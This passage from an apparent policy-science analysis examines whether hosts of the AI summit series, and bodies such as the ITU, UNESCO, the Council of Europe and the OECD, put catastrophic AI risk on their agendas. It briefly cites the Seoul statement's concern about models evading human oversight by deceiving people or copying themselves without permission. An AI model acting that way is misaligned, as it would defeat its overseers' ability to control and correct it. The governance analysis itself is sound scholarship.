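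The single text is probably the most useful of these tools. Suppose thirty governments would sign a declaration on catastrophic harm rather than leave without an agreement, and would also sign one on jobs and energy. The chair can then choose between the two by deciding which text to circulate, and no delegation has to change its mind. A government's signature is therefore good evidence that it will tolerate a text, but not that it would have written the same one itself.

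A chair can get agreement only on a text that governments prefer to having no text. Underdal's law describes this limit, and Tallberg's theory is about which of the acceptable texts governments adopt.

### A series without a charter

Most chairs work within limits that others set. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who studied chairs at the UN, trace a chair's success to the mandate, available resources and formal constraints, above all the decision-making rules. The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue, for example, had to work with the seven subjects in resolution 79/325.

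The host of an AI summit inherits no set agenda and can change the subject of the meeting, whereas a UN chair can usually shift only the emphasis. The summit series has no founding treaty, no permanent staff and no rule about who attends. Vabulas and Snidal (2013), in *Organization without delegation*, call bodies of this type informal intergovernmental organisations and include the G7 and similar groups, although the G7 has fixed members. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo from an Oxford research group, called the AI series "an improvised sequence of summits" that relied heavily on each host.

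The lack of a secretariat does not clearly strengthen the host. Tallberg treats secretariats as a resource for the chair, because their staff supply expert knowledge and advice on procedure. A host without one has to find both in its own ministries. That is easier for Britain, which had officials working on frontier AI, than for a government that has never dealt with the subject. Velasco and colleagues warned that later hosts might lack the early hosts' expertise in advanced AI.

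On the other hand, permanent staff put last year's unfinished promises back on the agenda, so a host who wants to drop one has to do so openly. Nobody has that job in the AI series. A host therefore gets less help than a UN chair but also less resistance, and the lack of resistance probably matters more when the host wants to change the subject.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain convened the first summit, in November 2023, "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It deliberately kept the agenda narrow. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four subjects: misuse of AI, mainly by non-state actors; unexpected capabilities; "rogue AI"; and the effects of AI as it spreads through society. Misuse and rogue AI could both lead to catastrophe.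 The discussion was calmer than this list suggests, and CSIS quotes the view that current systems were "relatively easily controlled".

Britain also shaped the agenda through its choice of guests. It invited nine countries, including Kenya, Saudi Arabia and China, that belonged to none of the existing groups working on AI (the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI). It left out most civil-society groups, which met at the British Library instead. On the second day it held a smaller session on testing AI models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten technology companies as participants, but not China.

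These two meetings gave Britain a broad declaration that China signed and a closer arrangement on testing among friendly governments. The twenty-eight countries and the EU must have settled the declaration's wording before the summit, because Britain published it on the opening day (James and Suleiman, 2023, *Britain publishes 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety*).

The phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm" is enough to code the declaration as "named". The declaration also rates as "acted on", because governments resolved in it to intensify their cooperation on the risks of frontier AI and to support an international network for research on frontier AI safety. Both commitments address the danger it describes. A strict coder could object that governments promised only to study and talk about the problem. The discussion rates as "acted on" too, because the British agenda included the session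 on testing.

South Korea hosted the second summit in May 2024, with Britain as co-chair, and added innovation and inclusivity to safety as official themes. The series therefore began to widen in Seoul, but its language on severe risk became more precise. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised that models could pose "severe risks" if they could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing or using chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of models able to "evade human oversight", for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission.

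The ministers also set themselves a task. They planned to identify the thresholds at which the risks from a frontier model would become severe without safeguards, and they hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The statement rates as "acted on", with less room for argument than the Bletchley text, and so does the discussion. (Companies made safety pledges of their own in Seoul.)

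Twenty-seven countries and the EU supported the ministerial statement. China attended the ministers' meeting but was not part of the agreements (MLex, 2024). It is unclear whether China refused to join or the co-chairs never expected it to. The leaders' meeting was smaller. The *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024) lists as participants the same ten countries and the EU that had met on the second day at Bletchley.

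The host of the Seoul summit broadened the agenda, yet governments said more about severe danger, perhaps because the British co-chair kept the earlier work going. This counts against the view that a broad agenda crowds out catastrophic risk.

### Paris and New Delhi

France co-chaired the third summit with India in February 2025. The summit's stated purpose was to advance the public interest and narrow digital divides. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists its themes as public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. France also had a commercial interest in the summit. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and French start-ups featured prominently in the programme.

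The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has one short paragraph on "Trust and Safety". In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only dangers they promised to keep working on were "the risks of AI to information integrity". The text does not mention weapons, loss of control, severe harm or the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul, so it rates as general.

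Severe risk was discussed at the Paris summit but given little prominence. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, describes participating organisations hastily arranging presentations on security threats in hotels around the city, away from the summit. The International AI Safety Report was given a back room. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, dismissed existential risk as "science fiction". Both pieces are critical of the summit and come from writers who had wanted one like Bletchley, but they agree on the facts. The discussion barely rates as "named", and only because the report had a side event.

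Canada's list of signatories has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a later count of 64. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". It also cited the "national interest", according to Agence Europe's *AI summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*.

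Washington gave no immediate reason for not signing, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, and he attacked burdensome regulation. Many observers attributed the refusal to the statement's language on diversity and inclusion. Britain's objection was partly that the text did too little about security, so the two governments seem to have had very different reasons for not signing.

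India hosted the fourth summit, in February 2026, and wanted to shift discussion towards "demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (2026), a think tank. It organised the agenda around seven "chakras", or pillars. One was "Secure and Trusted AI", and others included access to computing resources, skills, science and energy efficiency. About 300,000 people came, and the government announced pledges of more than $250 billion for infrastructure investment.

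*AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces the New Delhi declaration in full. One sentence resembles a sentence in the 2023 Bletchley declaration, where governments wrote that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". The New Delhi declaration does not mention severe harm, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in barely two pages.

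That wording helped get the United States to sign the declaration. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) counts 91 other signatories, including China, the rest of the G7 and some international organisations. The count on the last day of the summit had been 88. Brookings thinks the United States could sign because the declaration's arrangements were voluntary and non-binding. The American delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

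Speakers went much further than the declaration. Yoshua Bengio presented the safety report, and Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international body for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The discussion rates as "named" rather than "acted on" because the proposal came from a company and no government took it up in the declaration. Companies also made new pledges in New Delhi, milder than those from Seoul.

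| Summit | Host's stated aim | Behind the main text | Strongest words on danger | Discussed | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Safe development of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Acted on | Acted on |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU | "severe risks" from weapons and evasion of oversight | Acted on | Acted on |
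| Paris, 2025 | Public interest and narrower digital divides | 58 countries and two organisations at first | "risks of AI to information integrity" | Named | General |
| New Delhi, 2026 | "Demonstrable impact" and inclusive growth | 88 countries and organisations at first | "potential security aspects" | Named | General |

### When France changed the subject

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, three weeks before the Paris summit, and his government had little patience for AI safety. A wish to please him could fully explain why France dropped catastrophic risk only if the French agenda changed after he won the election, or at least after he took office.

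| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Governments at Bletchley look forward to "future international AI Safety Summits" |
| May 2024 | Governments in Seoul call the French meeting the "AI Action Summit" |
| About July 2024 | France and India start a working group on AI governance |
| 5 November 2024 | Trump wins the American election |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office |
| 5–6 February 2025 | EU governments approve the Paris statement |
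| 10–11 February 2025 | The summit meets in Paris |

The best evidence is the new title, which appears in both the ministerial statement and the leaders' text, the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). France had therefore taken the word "safety" out of the title eight months before the change of government in Washington, and Joe Biden's administration signed the ministerial statement containing the new title.

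The preparations were also broad. Singh and Verdier's *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* describes the working group they chaired for India and France, which brought together 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society groups. The group took "a broad lens", from technical standards to ethics guidelines, and met for seven months. If it finished around the time of the summit, it began in about July 2024, four months before the American election. In January 2025, Velasco and colleagues already described separate French tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture.

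American preferences therefore cannot fully explain why the agenda changed. But a broader agenda could still include severe risk, as the Seoul summit had shown. In May 2024 ministers still expected to discuss proposals on severe-risk thresholds around the time of the French summit, and the working group's remit included safety frameworks. Severe risk was dropped entirely from the statement sometime between then and February 2025, but no public draft shows when.

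The last stage of drafting overlapped with the new US administration. EU governments received the text for approval on 5 February and had all agreed to it by the evening of the 6th, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). American officials had about two weeks before the 5th to ask for changes. RUSI's commentary cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI, and the United Nations.

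This report is weaker evidence of American influence than it seems, because the signatories of the statement still wrote about the energy use of AI and "an international discussion on AI and environment". They also referred to General Assembly resolutions and the Global Digital Compact. France thus ignored two of the three demands, even though doing so made an American signature less likely. It may have conceded the third, on existential risk, because it lost nothing by doing so, since the head of its summit thought such risk was science fiction. Or the subject may never have been in the draft.

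The text hardly changed in the final days. The 7 February version, in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), differs from the final one in a sentence about mapping the field of AI governance. Neither version mentions severe harm.

### When India set its agenda

The timing test works less well for New Delhi. The signatories in Paris did not include a summit in India in their list of upcoming AI meetings, which ranged from Kigali to the World AI Conference. By June 2025 the Swiss government was treating India as the organiser of the next summit, in early 2026. India therefore settled its seven pillars after the Trump administration had taken office, so the dates don't show whether the pillars reflect India's own wishes or American ones.

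However, India already preferred a broad agenda before it hosted the summit. Its technology ministry co-chaired the Paris working group from mid-2024. India's domestic reasons are also the easiest to see of any host's, since the government used the summit to launch Indian AI models and attract investors.

The New Delhi text fits what the United States reportedly wanted better than the Paris text does. It doesn't mention existential risk or the United Nations, and DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) calls the omission of the UN's new Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue "particularly striking". The environment remains only in a passage on energy and natural resources. The United States signed the text, and India may have written it to secure that signature, in which case the outcome reflects both India's agenda and what the United States would accept.

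### The same governments as guests and as hosts

France and India are better evidence of the power of hosts than the dates are. Both backed the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement, which included passages on biological weapons and on models that evade oversight. Their governments accepted strong language on severe risk as guests but left it out of the texts they drafted as hosts, even though Macron and Narendra Modi were in power throughout.

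As host in 2023, Britain could put frontier AI at the centre of a declaration that China and the United States both signed. In 2025 it still wanted more attention to security, but as a guest it could only decline to sign. The comparison is not perfect, because a new party had come to power in between. However, the new government shared the concern. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

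This is what Tallberg's theory would predict. Many governments had no firm view on whether a summit declaration should mention catastrophic harm, and they signed whatever the host gave them. The Seoul statement described severe risks in detail, and the Paris statement nine months later did not mention them. Twenty-one of the twenty-seven countries behind the Seoul statement are also on the Canadian list of Paris signatories.

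Governments choose to host for their own reasons, though. Britain started the series because its government was already worried about frontier AI, and France wanted the third summit when it had a national AI company to promote. Some of the apparent effect of hosting may therefore come from which governments volunteer, and when. This does not refute the theory, because a volunteer still needs control of the agenda to get its way. But the four summits provide no evidence of what a reluctant or indifferent host would do.

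### Growth and completion

A more innocent explanation for the change is that the series grew from 29 participants to about 90, and many of the newcomers had more immediate concerns than the behaviour of frontier models. Brookings says the focus moved from safety to the spread of AI because of "the desire of much of the world to get in on AI" and a fear of exclusion. If this is right, any host would have ended up with a text like New Delhi's.

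In the French case, the timing counts against the idea that a larger membership changed the agenda. France renamed the summit when the group still had about thirty members, before the large expansion. Hosts also decide whom to invite, so they are partly responsible for that growth. A smaller group can still agree a text at a large summit. Britain and South Korea had both held a session for ten countries and the EU alongside the main meeting, and France or India could have done the same for the severe-risk thresholds.

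The explanation is more plausible for New Delhi. India was the first host from the Global South and made wide access its theme, and a declaration that ninety governments could sign was always going to be broad. But the size of the group better explains why new subjects were added than why catastrophic harm was left out. One sentence on it would have added little length, and both India and China had accepted such a sentence at Bletchley.

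Others might argue that Bletchley and Seoul had already done what was needed. The early summits led to national safety institutes, company pledges and a regular scientific report, all of which could continue without a declaration. The network of safety institutes still exists, and Bengio's group published again in 2026. DFRLab makes the related point, in India's defence, that earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either and had concentrated on practical results.

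Ministers said in Seoul that they wanted proposals on thresholds before the French summit. The Paris statement contains neither the proposals nor a new date for them, and it acknowledges the earlier summits in one sentence. This suggests that the host dropped the task, not that the group completed it, although officials may have continued the work in private.

### Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit. The Swiss Federal Council announced in June 2025 that it wanted to host (*Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025), and at New Delhi in February 2026 it secured Geneva as the venue. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

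The Geneva summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the title "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity for all, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". On the scale used here, this language is general and close to the wording from Paris. The Swiss could still change the framework, which they describe as open enough to take in new developments. They have changed it before, since Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025) named human and fundamental rights as one focus, and neither of the two priorities from August 2026 mentions them.

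The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle-physics laboratory CERN, to coordinate preparations for the 2027 Geneva AI summit. Three departments and some other federal agencies will share the work, with the department for environment, transport, energy and communications in the lead. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) says that the main event will cost about six million francs and that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda. In the months before the summit, governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups can take part in events called "Road to Geneva". People who want severe risk on the agenda can ask for it there, but the Swiss government will decide what the agenda includes.

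### Proposals to tie the host's hands

Velasco and colleagues wanted to make the series less dependent on such decisions. In a memo that drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, they recommended two tracks. The first would always deal with the governance of advanced AI, and a core group of leading AI countries would set its agenda. The second would deal with AI in the public interest, and the host would set its agenda and could invite a wider group of countries.

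Several other changes would support the fixed track:

- A small team would stay in place from one summit to the next and work with staff whom the host appoints.
- The previous, current and next hosts would coordinate as a "troika".
- Countries would bid to host, and the core group would choose among them two years ahead.
- Technical and ministerial meetings between summits would check progress on earlier promises.

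The troika has a precedent in the G20, which has no secretariat. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* describes how the G20 manages by linking successive chairs in this way and by relying on sherpas, the officials who prepare meetings for their leaders. The AI summits have had parts of this system. The safety agenda survived when South Korea shared the chair with Britain, the previous host, but not when France shared it with India, the next host. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that sharing the chair helps preserve an agenda when the partner has earlier commitments to protect.

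The plan probably would not have kept the severe-risk language in the Paris statement. Under the memo's terms, hosts would "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables", so France could have published the same statement. A standing committee would at least have presented the thresholds to ministers. But the United States would have sat on that committee, and from January 2025 its representatives would have answered to Trump. The reform shifts power from the host to the leading AI countries, which helps only if they are more interested in severe risks than the host is.

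Ó hÉigeartaigh drew a different lesson from Paris, arguing in his RUSI commentary that it would be a mistake to steer the Indian summit back to Bletchley's goals. He thought a meeting that tried to cover extreme risk, economic growth and social harms together would produce weak results on all of them. He preferred separate channels for safety and security, in which technical experts and, at first, a few governments such as Britain and the United States would focus narrowly on the most advanced models. He thought Washington would accept this more readily than broad regulation.

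A separate channel would not depend on the whims of each new host, but heads of government would no longer attend. Velasco and colleagues credit these leaders' attendance with persuading companies to take safety more seriously and strengthening their internal safety teams. Officials who meet quietly to compare test results cannot put the same pressure on companies.

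## Mandates and secretariats

Unlike the AI summits, older organisations have a founding task and permanent staff. Officials from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the OECD all attended the Bletchley summit in 2023, so all four had heard the case for worrying about frontier AI. Only the OECD seems to have done sustained work on it, and its members never adopted the result.

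### What "not our job" can mean

People who explain a forum's silence by saying that catastrophe is "not its job" may mean that its mandate excludes the subject or that its staff don't know how to work on it.

A forum's mandate can limit which questions it is able to pursue. In 1993 the World Health Organization asked the International Court of Justice whether using nuclear weapons would break international law. In 1996 the Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three, because the WHO's mandate covered the health effects of such weapons but not their legality. On the same day, the Court gave an opinion on a similar question from the UN General Assembly, which had many of the same member governments but a much wider mandate.

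The claim about staff owes most to the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore. Their *Rules for the World* (2004) argued that international bureaucracies have power of their own, because governments defer to their expertise and their officials decide how to classify problems. Economists at the International Monetary Fund traced payments crises to the variables in their models, such as domestic credit, and when the Fund's programmes failed, they extended them to more of a country's economy. In Rwanda in 1994, UN officials could have recommended doing more under the UN's mandate, but they treated the start of a genocide as the breakdown of a ceasefire, a problem for which they had rules about neutrality and consent.

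| Type of body | What its mandate predicts | What its staff's training predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications | Dangers to networks or through them, such as AI-run attacks | Technical standards, connectivity, training courses |
| Culture and education | Effects on schools, science, languages and the media | Ethical guidance and country assessments |
| Human rights | Any harm to rights, including mass death, since there is a right to life | Legal duties, impact assessments, remedies for individuals |
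| Economic | Almost anything that affects prosperity | Indicators, surveys, reporting forms, scenarios |
| Technical testing | The dangers its founders gave it to study | Tests and advice on testing, whatever the stated purpose |

The two columns often match, since organisations hire people to carry out their mandates. They differ if staff take up a subject that the organisation's members never assigned to them, or if members rewrite the mandate but the staff stay the same.

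A staff study is neither an agenda item nor an agreed text. It counts here as discussion, because no government has consented to it.

### The ITU and the people offline

The ITU began in 1865 as a union of telegraph administrations. Its constitution gives it the task of promoting cooperation for the "improvement and rational use of telecommunications of all kinds". It allocates radio frequencies, writes technical standards and helps poorer countries build networks. Its staff are largely engineers, spectrum specialists and development officials. Its head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has worked in telecommunications policy for more than three decades, according to Business News This Week's *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (2026).

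Members gave the ITU an explicit role in AI at their 2022 conference in Bucharest. The Secretary-General's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* describes that work under three pillars: solutions and knowledge, skills and capacity, and standards and policy. It also mentions a request for more funding for AI activities, which Barnett and Finnemore would have expected.

The ITU has held its AI for Good summit since 2017. In a summit speech published by the ITU, Bogdan-Martin named the problems that AI itself was causing: electricity use, disrupted jobs, growing divides and 2.2 billion people still offline. The Broadband Commission, which the ITU runs with UNESCO, had made a similar list in 2024 that included energy consumption, misinformation, bias and gender discrimination.

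In July 2026 the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, with about 44 heads of state, agency chiefs and executives. Its *About the Commission* mentions urgent questions of trust, accountability and human agency. But the commission builds on the Broadband Commission, and Tanner and colleagues report that at its first meeting it described its priority as bridging the digital divide for the 2.2 billion people who are offline. This priority was predictable from the staff who prepared the meeting.

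The ITU's member governments have kept to the same subjects. In November 2026, 179 member states met in Doha for the conference that sets the organisation's four-year programme. IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) gives the agreed priorities, which range from submarine cables to radio frequencies for lunar exploration. On AI, members agreed in general terms to promote "secure and interoperable use", international standards, and skills for developing countries.

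The mandate did allow members to take up some catastrophic AI risks. An AI system that took down telephone networks across a continent would be a telecommunications problem by any reading, and so would one that spread by copying itself from network to network. Members put the resilience of digital infrastructure on their list in Doha but did not link it to the dangers of AI. The mandate alone therefore doesn't explain the omission.

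The ITU's staff have come closer to addressing catastrophic AI risk than its members have. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), they describe the frameworks for "severe risk" that companies promised in Seoul, and unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on AI safety and military AI. The report summarises other people's work, but that is just enough to rate the ITU "named" on what was discussed. The official programme of the 2026 summit, with sessions on the security of AI agents, testing, deepfakes and energy, would have supported only a "general" rating.

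### UNESCO's ethics and the Council of Europe's law

UNESCO's constitution directs it to contribute to peace and security by "promoting collaboration among the nations through education, science and culture". That mandate could be read broadly enough to include work on catastrophic risk, but UNESCO's staff specialise in education, heritage, science policy and the media. A smaller group works on ethics, and it spent decades on bioethics before turning to AI.

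UNESCO's main text on AI is the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 member states adopted in November 2021. Two of its provisions come close to addressing severe harm. Governments agreed that humans should make the final decision if the effects could be "irreversible or difficult to reverse", and that, as a rule, nobody should cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Both provisions concern particular decisions about particular people, such as whom a hospital treats. The Recommendation also calls for preventing safety risks but doesn't name any large ones. It was adopted a year before ChatGPT was released, which partly excuses the omission.

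UNESCO's response to an open letter in March 2023 is more revealing. The letter, signed by more than a thousand people, asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems and questioned whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. Within days UNESCO cited the letter in a press release and called on governments to implement its existing 2021 Recommendation without delay. The ethical issues it listed were discrimination, disinformation, privacy, and human and environmental rights, but not loss of control.

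UNESCO has since published guidance on generative AI in schools, a study of bias against women in language models, and a guide to red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Frontier AI companies use red teaming to check whether their models would help someone with biological weapons. UNESCO's 2025 guide teaches people to look for gender bias and ways AI can assist abuse of women. In this case, the staff's training predicted the guide's subject very well. UNESCO rates as general on both counts.

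The Council of Europe, which has 46 members and is separate from the EU, exists to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its secretariat in Strasbourg consists largely of lawyers. Its Framework Convention on AI, adopted on 17 May 2024, is meant to ensure that activities within the lifecycle of AI systems are "fully consistent" with the same three principles. It is the first treaty on AI open to countries worldwide, and the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel helped negotiate it.

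The convention has three exclusions that bear on severe risk, and they have different origins:

- National defence falls outside it entirely. Almost the same words stand in the organisation's founding statute of 1949, so the drafters had little choice.
- Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. The statute contains no such rule. Negotiators put this one in because governments wanted it.
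- Research and development on systems not yet available for use falls outside it too, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Only the defence exclusion is good evidence for the claim about mandates. Like the UN's non-military clause, none of the three exclusions rules out catastrophic AI risk entirely, since the treaty still covers misuse by criminals. The research exclusion matters more for loss of control, because a company might lose control of a model before releasing it, though a test with that outcome would presumably fall under the exception.

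Human-rights law can deal with mass casualties. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the slum beside it. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the right to life, because officials knew of the danger and failed to act. A lawyer could use the same reasoning to argue that states have a duty to regulate frontier AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI requires parties to weigh the severity and probability of harm, and to assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. But it ties these requirements to human rights, democracy and the rule of law in general. The Council's later method for assessing AI systems, known as HUDERIA, also starts from the people whose rights a given system affects.

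### The OECD, where staff went further than members

The OECD secretariat was working on catastrophic AI risk before most foreign ministries had heard of it, although its mandate and its staff's training gave little reason to expect this. The OECD's 38 member countries set it up to promote policies that "improve the economic and social well-being of people around the world", according to its concept note. The secretariat consists mainly of economists and policy analysts, who collect statistics and compare what governments do.

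On 20 October 2022, six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, OECD staff held a workshop for a project called "Anticipating and Managing Emerging Global Existential Risks". The published notes (OECD 2023) list nine OECD officials and eleven outsiders, including people from Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Participants agreed that AI could produce potentially existential risks and that these "merit the attention of governments". No government delegates took part, because the meeting was open only to experts and the secretariat, which wanted advice on its future work.

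The following July the staff set up an Expert Group on AI Futures, and 54 experts from at least 21 countries attended its first meeting (OECD, 2023). Its tasks, set out in a concept note (OECD, 2023), included considering artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that exceed human abilities across a broad range of activities. In the note, the OECD asserts a "broad consensus among experts" that governments should plan for this possibility and reduce its risks well in advance. The group's place in the organisation helps to explain how it could go this far. Governments sit on the OECD's Council, its committees and a working party on AI, and they adopt the texts. The expert group belongs to a network that, according to the note, advises the working party "in an informal capacity".

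By the summer of 2024 the group had identified 21 potential benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options (OECD, 2024). The staff then cut each list to ten. The resulting paper, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (OECD, 2024), includes cyberattacks, concentration of power and disasters in critical systems among its ten risks. Another is "misaligned objectives", which the staff illustrate in their OECD summary, *AI’s potential futures*, with a program that learns to discriminate when it sorts job applications. In the next sentence they warn of "possible catastrophic consequences" as systems become more autonomous. The warning does not follow clearly from the example, which is about what one would expect from people who study labour markets.

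OECD staff also worked on the severe-risk thresholds that ministers in Seoul had promised to work on. At a meeting three months before the Paris summit, an OECD official and two outside researchers presented early results of a survey on thresholds, with 166 answers from the organisation's network of experts and 45 from the public. Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They also thought that reliable methods for estimating the risks did not exist yet. The OECD's summary of the meeting (2025) records doubts about whether thresholds suit every kind of risk. The survey was far from an agreed threshold, but it was more than the summit's own participants had made public.

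At the same meeting, the group discussed projects for 2025. One proposal was to identify "red lines" in high-risk industries, meaning uses or behaviours of AI that governments should prohibit. Members of the Global Partnership on AI, which the OECD had absorbed that year, were reviewing the proposals in parallel. The experts broadly agreed to play to their "comparative advantage" and settled on scenarios of future AI capabilities. This reason is what Barnett and Finnemore would predict, since the group chose work for which it had a method. The choice may have been a retreat from a sensitive subject, but the record contains no objection from a government.

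In February 2026, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, which describes four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The fastest has a variant called "superintelligence". Hobbs and colleagues considered all four plausible on the available evidence and declined to assign probabilities. Nine governments, including those of India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, contributed comments. According to a notice at the front, the paper should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members.

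Given the staff's training, one would have expected work in this form (lists, surveys, scenarios) but on a different subject. One reason the subject differed is that the secretariat has a small foresight unit in the Secretary-General's office, whose job is to look for dangers the committees have missed. Another is recruitment. Hamish Hobbs attended the 2022 workshop for Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and drafted the 2026 paper as a member of the foresight unit. A few appointments can change what a secretariat's staff know, and the theory tends to give this too little weight when it treats a bureaucracy's culture as settled.

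Members moved much less. In May 2024 ministers revised the OECD's 2019 AI Principles, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour". The clause fits "general" better than "named" because it applies equally to a faulty chatbot and doesn't mention systems that resist correction, though it is close enough to loss of control that a generous coder would accept "named". In February 2026 the ministers and officials on the Global Partnership's council met in New Delhi, and the OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026) still describes their mission with the words "safe, secure and trustworthy". The OECD therefore rates as "named" on discussion and "general" on adopted texts.

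### A reporting form for the G7

In one case governments did ask the OECD's staff for something related to severe risk. In 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which covers weapons risks among many others. The G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains that the OECD designed a way to monitor the code "upon the request of the G7 membership". The OECD's officials were an obvious choice because they had long experience of questionnaires and peer review.

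The OECD's framework for monitoring the G7 Hiroshima AI code turns the code's eleven actions into questions that companies answer voluntarily and in public. Thirteen companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, committed to it at its launch in February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025). The first round produced 25 reports. The questions cover how companies assess and manage risk, but the framework does not require companies to stop at any level of danger.

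In May 2026 the staff issued a simpler second version, mainly for small and medium-sized firms. More than fifty organisations pledged to use it. The list published that month by the OECD (2026) includes OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral, as well as the Paris transport operator and a preparatory school. Google and Anthropic are not on it, though they could still submit reports. Wider participation is a sensible aim for a transparency scheme, but it means that much of the effort in a procedure for developers of the most advanced systems now goes to organisations that could not build one.

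It is unclear whether this idea came from OECD staff or the G7. The OECD has long worked to help small firms, which suggests its staff were following habit, but G7 digital ministers also welcomed the new version. Either way, the OECD received this task from seven governments, not from its whole membership, so whatever the framework does about severe risk belongs in the G7's record.

### The network that dropped "safety" from its name

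If mandates determine which forums take up catastrophic AI risk, a body created for AI safety should be the most likely to do so. Ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The institutes are government offices that study and test advanced models. Their staff are technical, and Britain's institute has recruited from frontier AI companies.

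The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes members as technical organisations that help governments "understand the risks posed by advanced AI systems". It sets out plans to cooperate on research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of more countries. Its closest reference to catastrophe is the phrase "potential global risks". Such general wording is surprising from the only body in this comparison with "safety" in its title. A lenient coder could still code the network as "acted on", because governments had promised such cooperation at Bletchley in response to the catastrophic harm they described there. A stricter reading, based on the wording alone, gives the network the same code as the resolution that created the UN's Scientific Panel.

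After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network dropped its year-old name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes this as a change of mandate as well as name. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the network's purpose as trust, adoption, jobs and keeping measurement up to date, and does not use the word "risk". MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* treats the change as part of a trend. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year.

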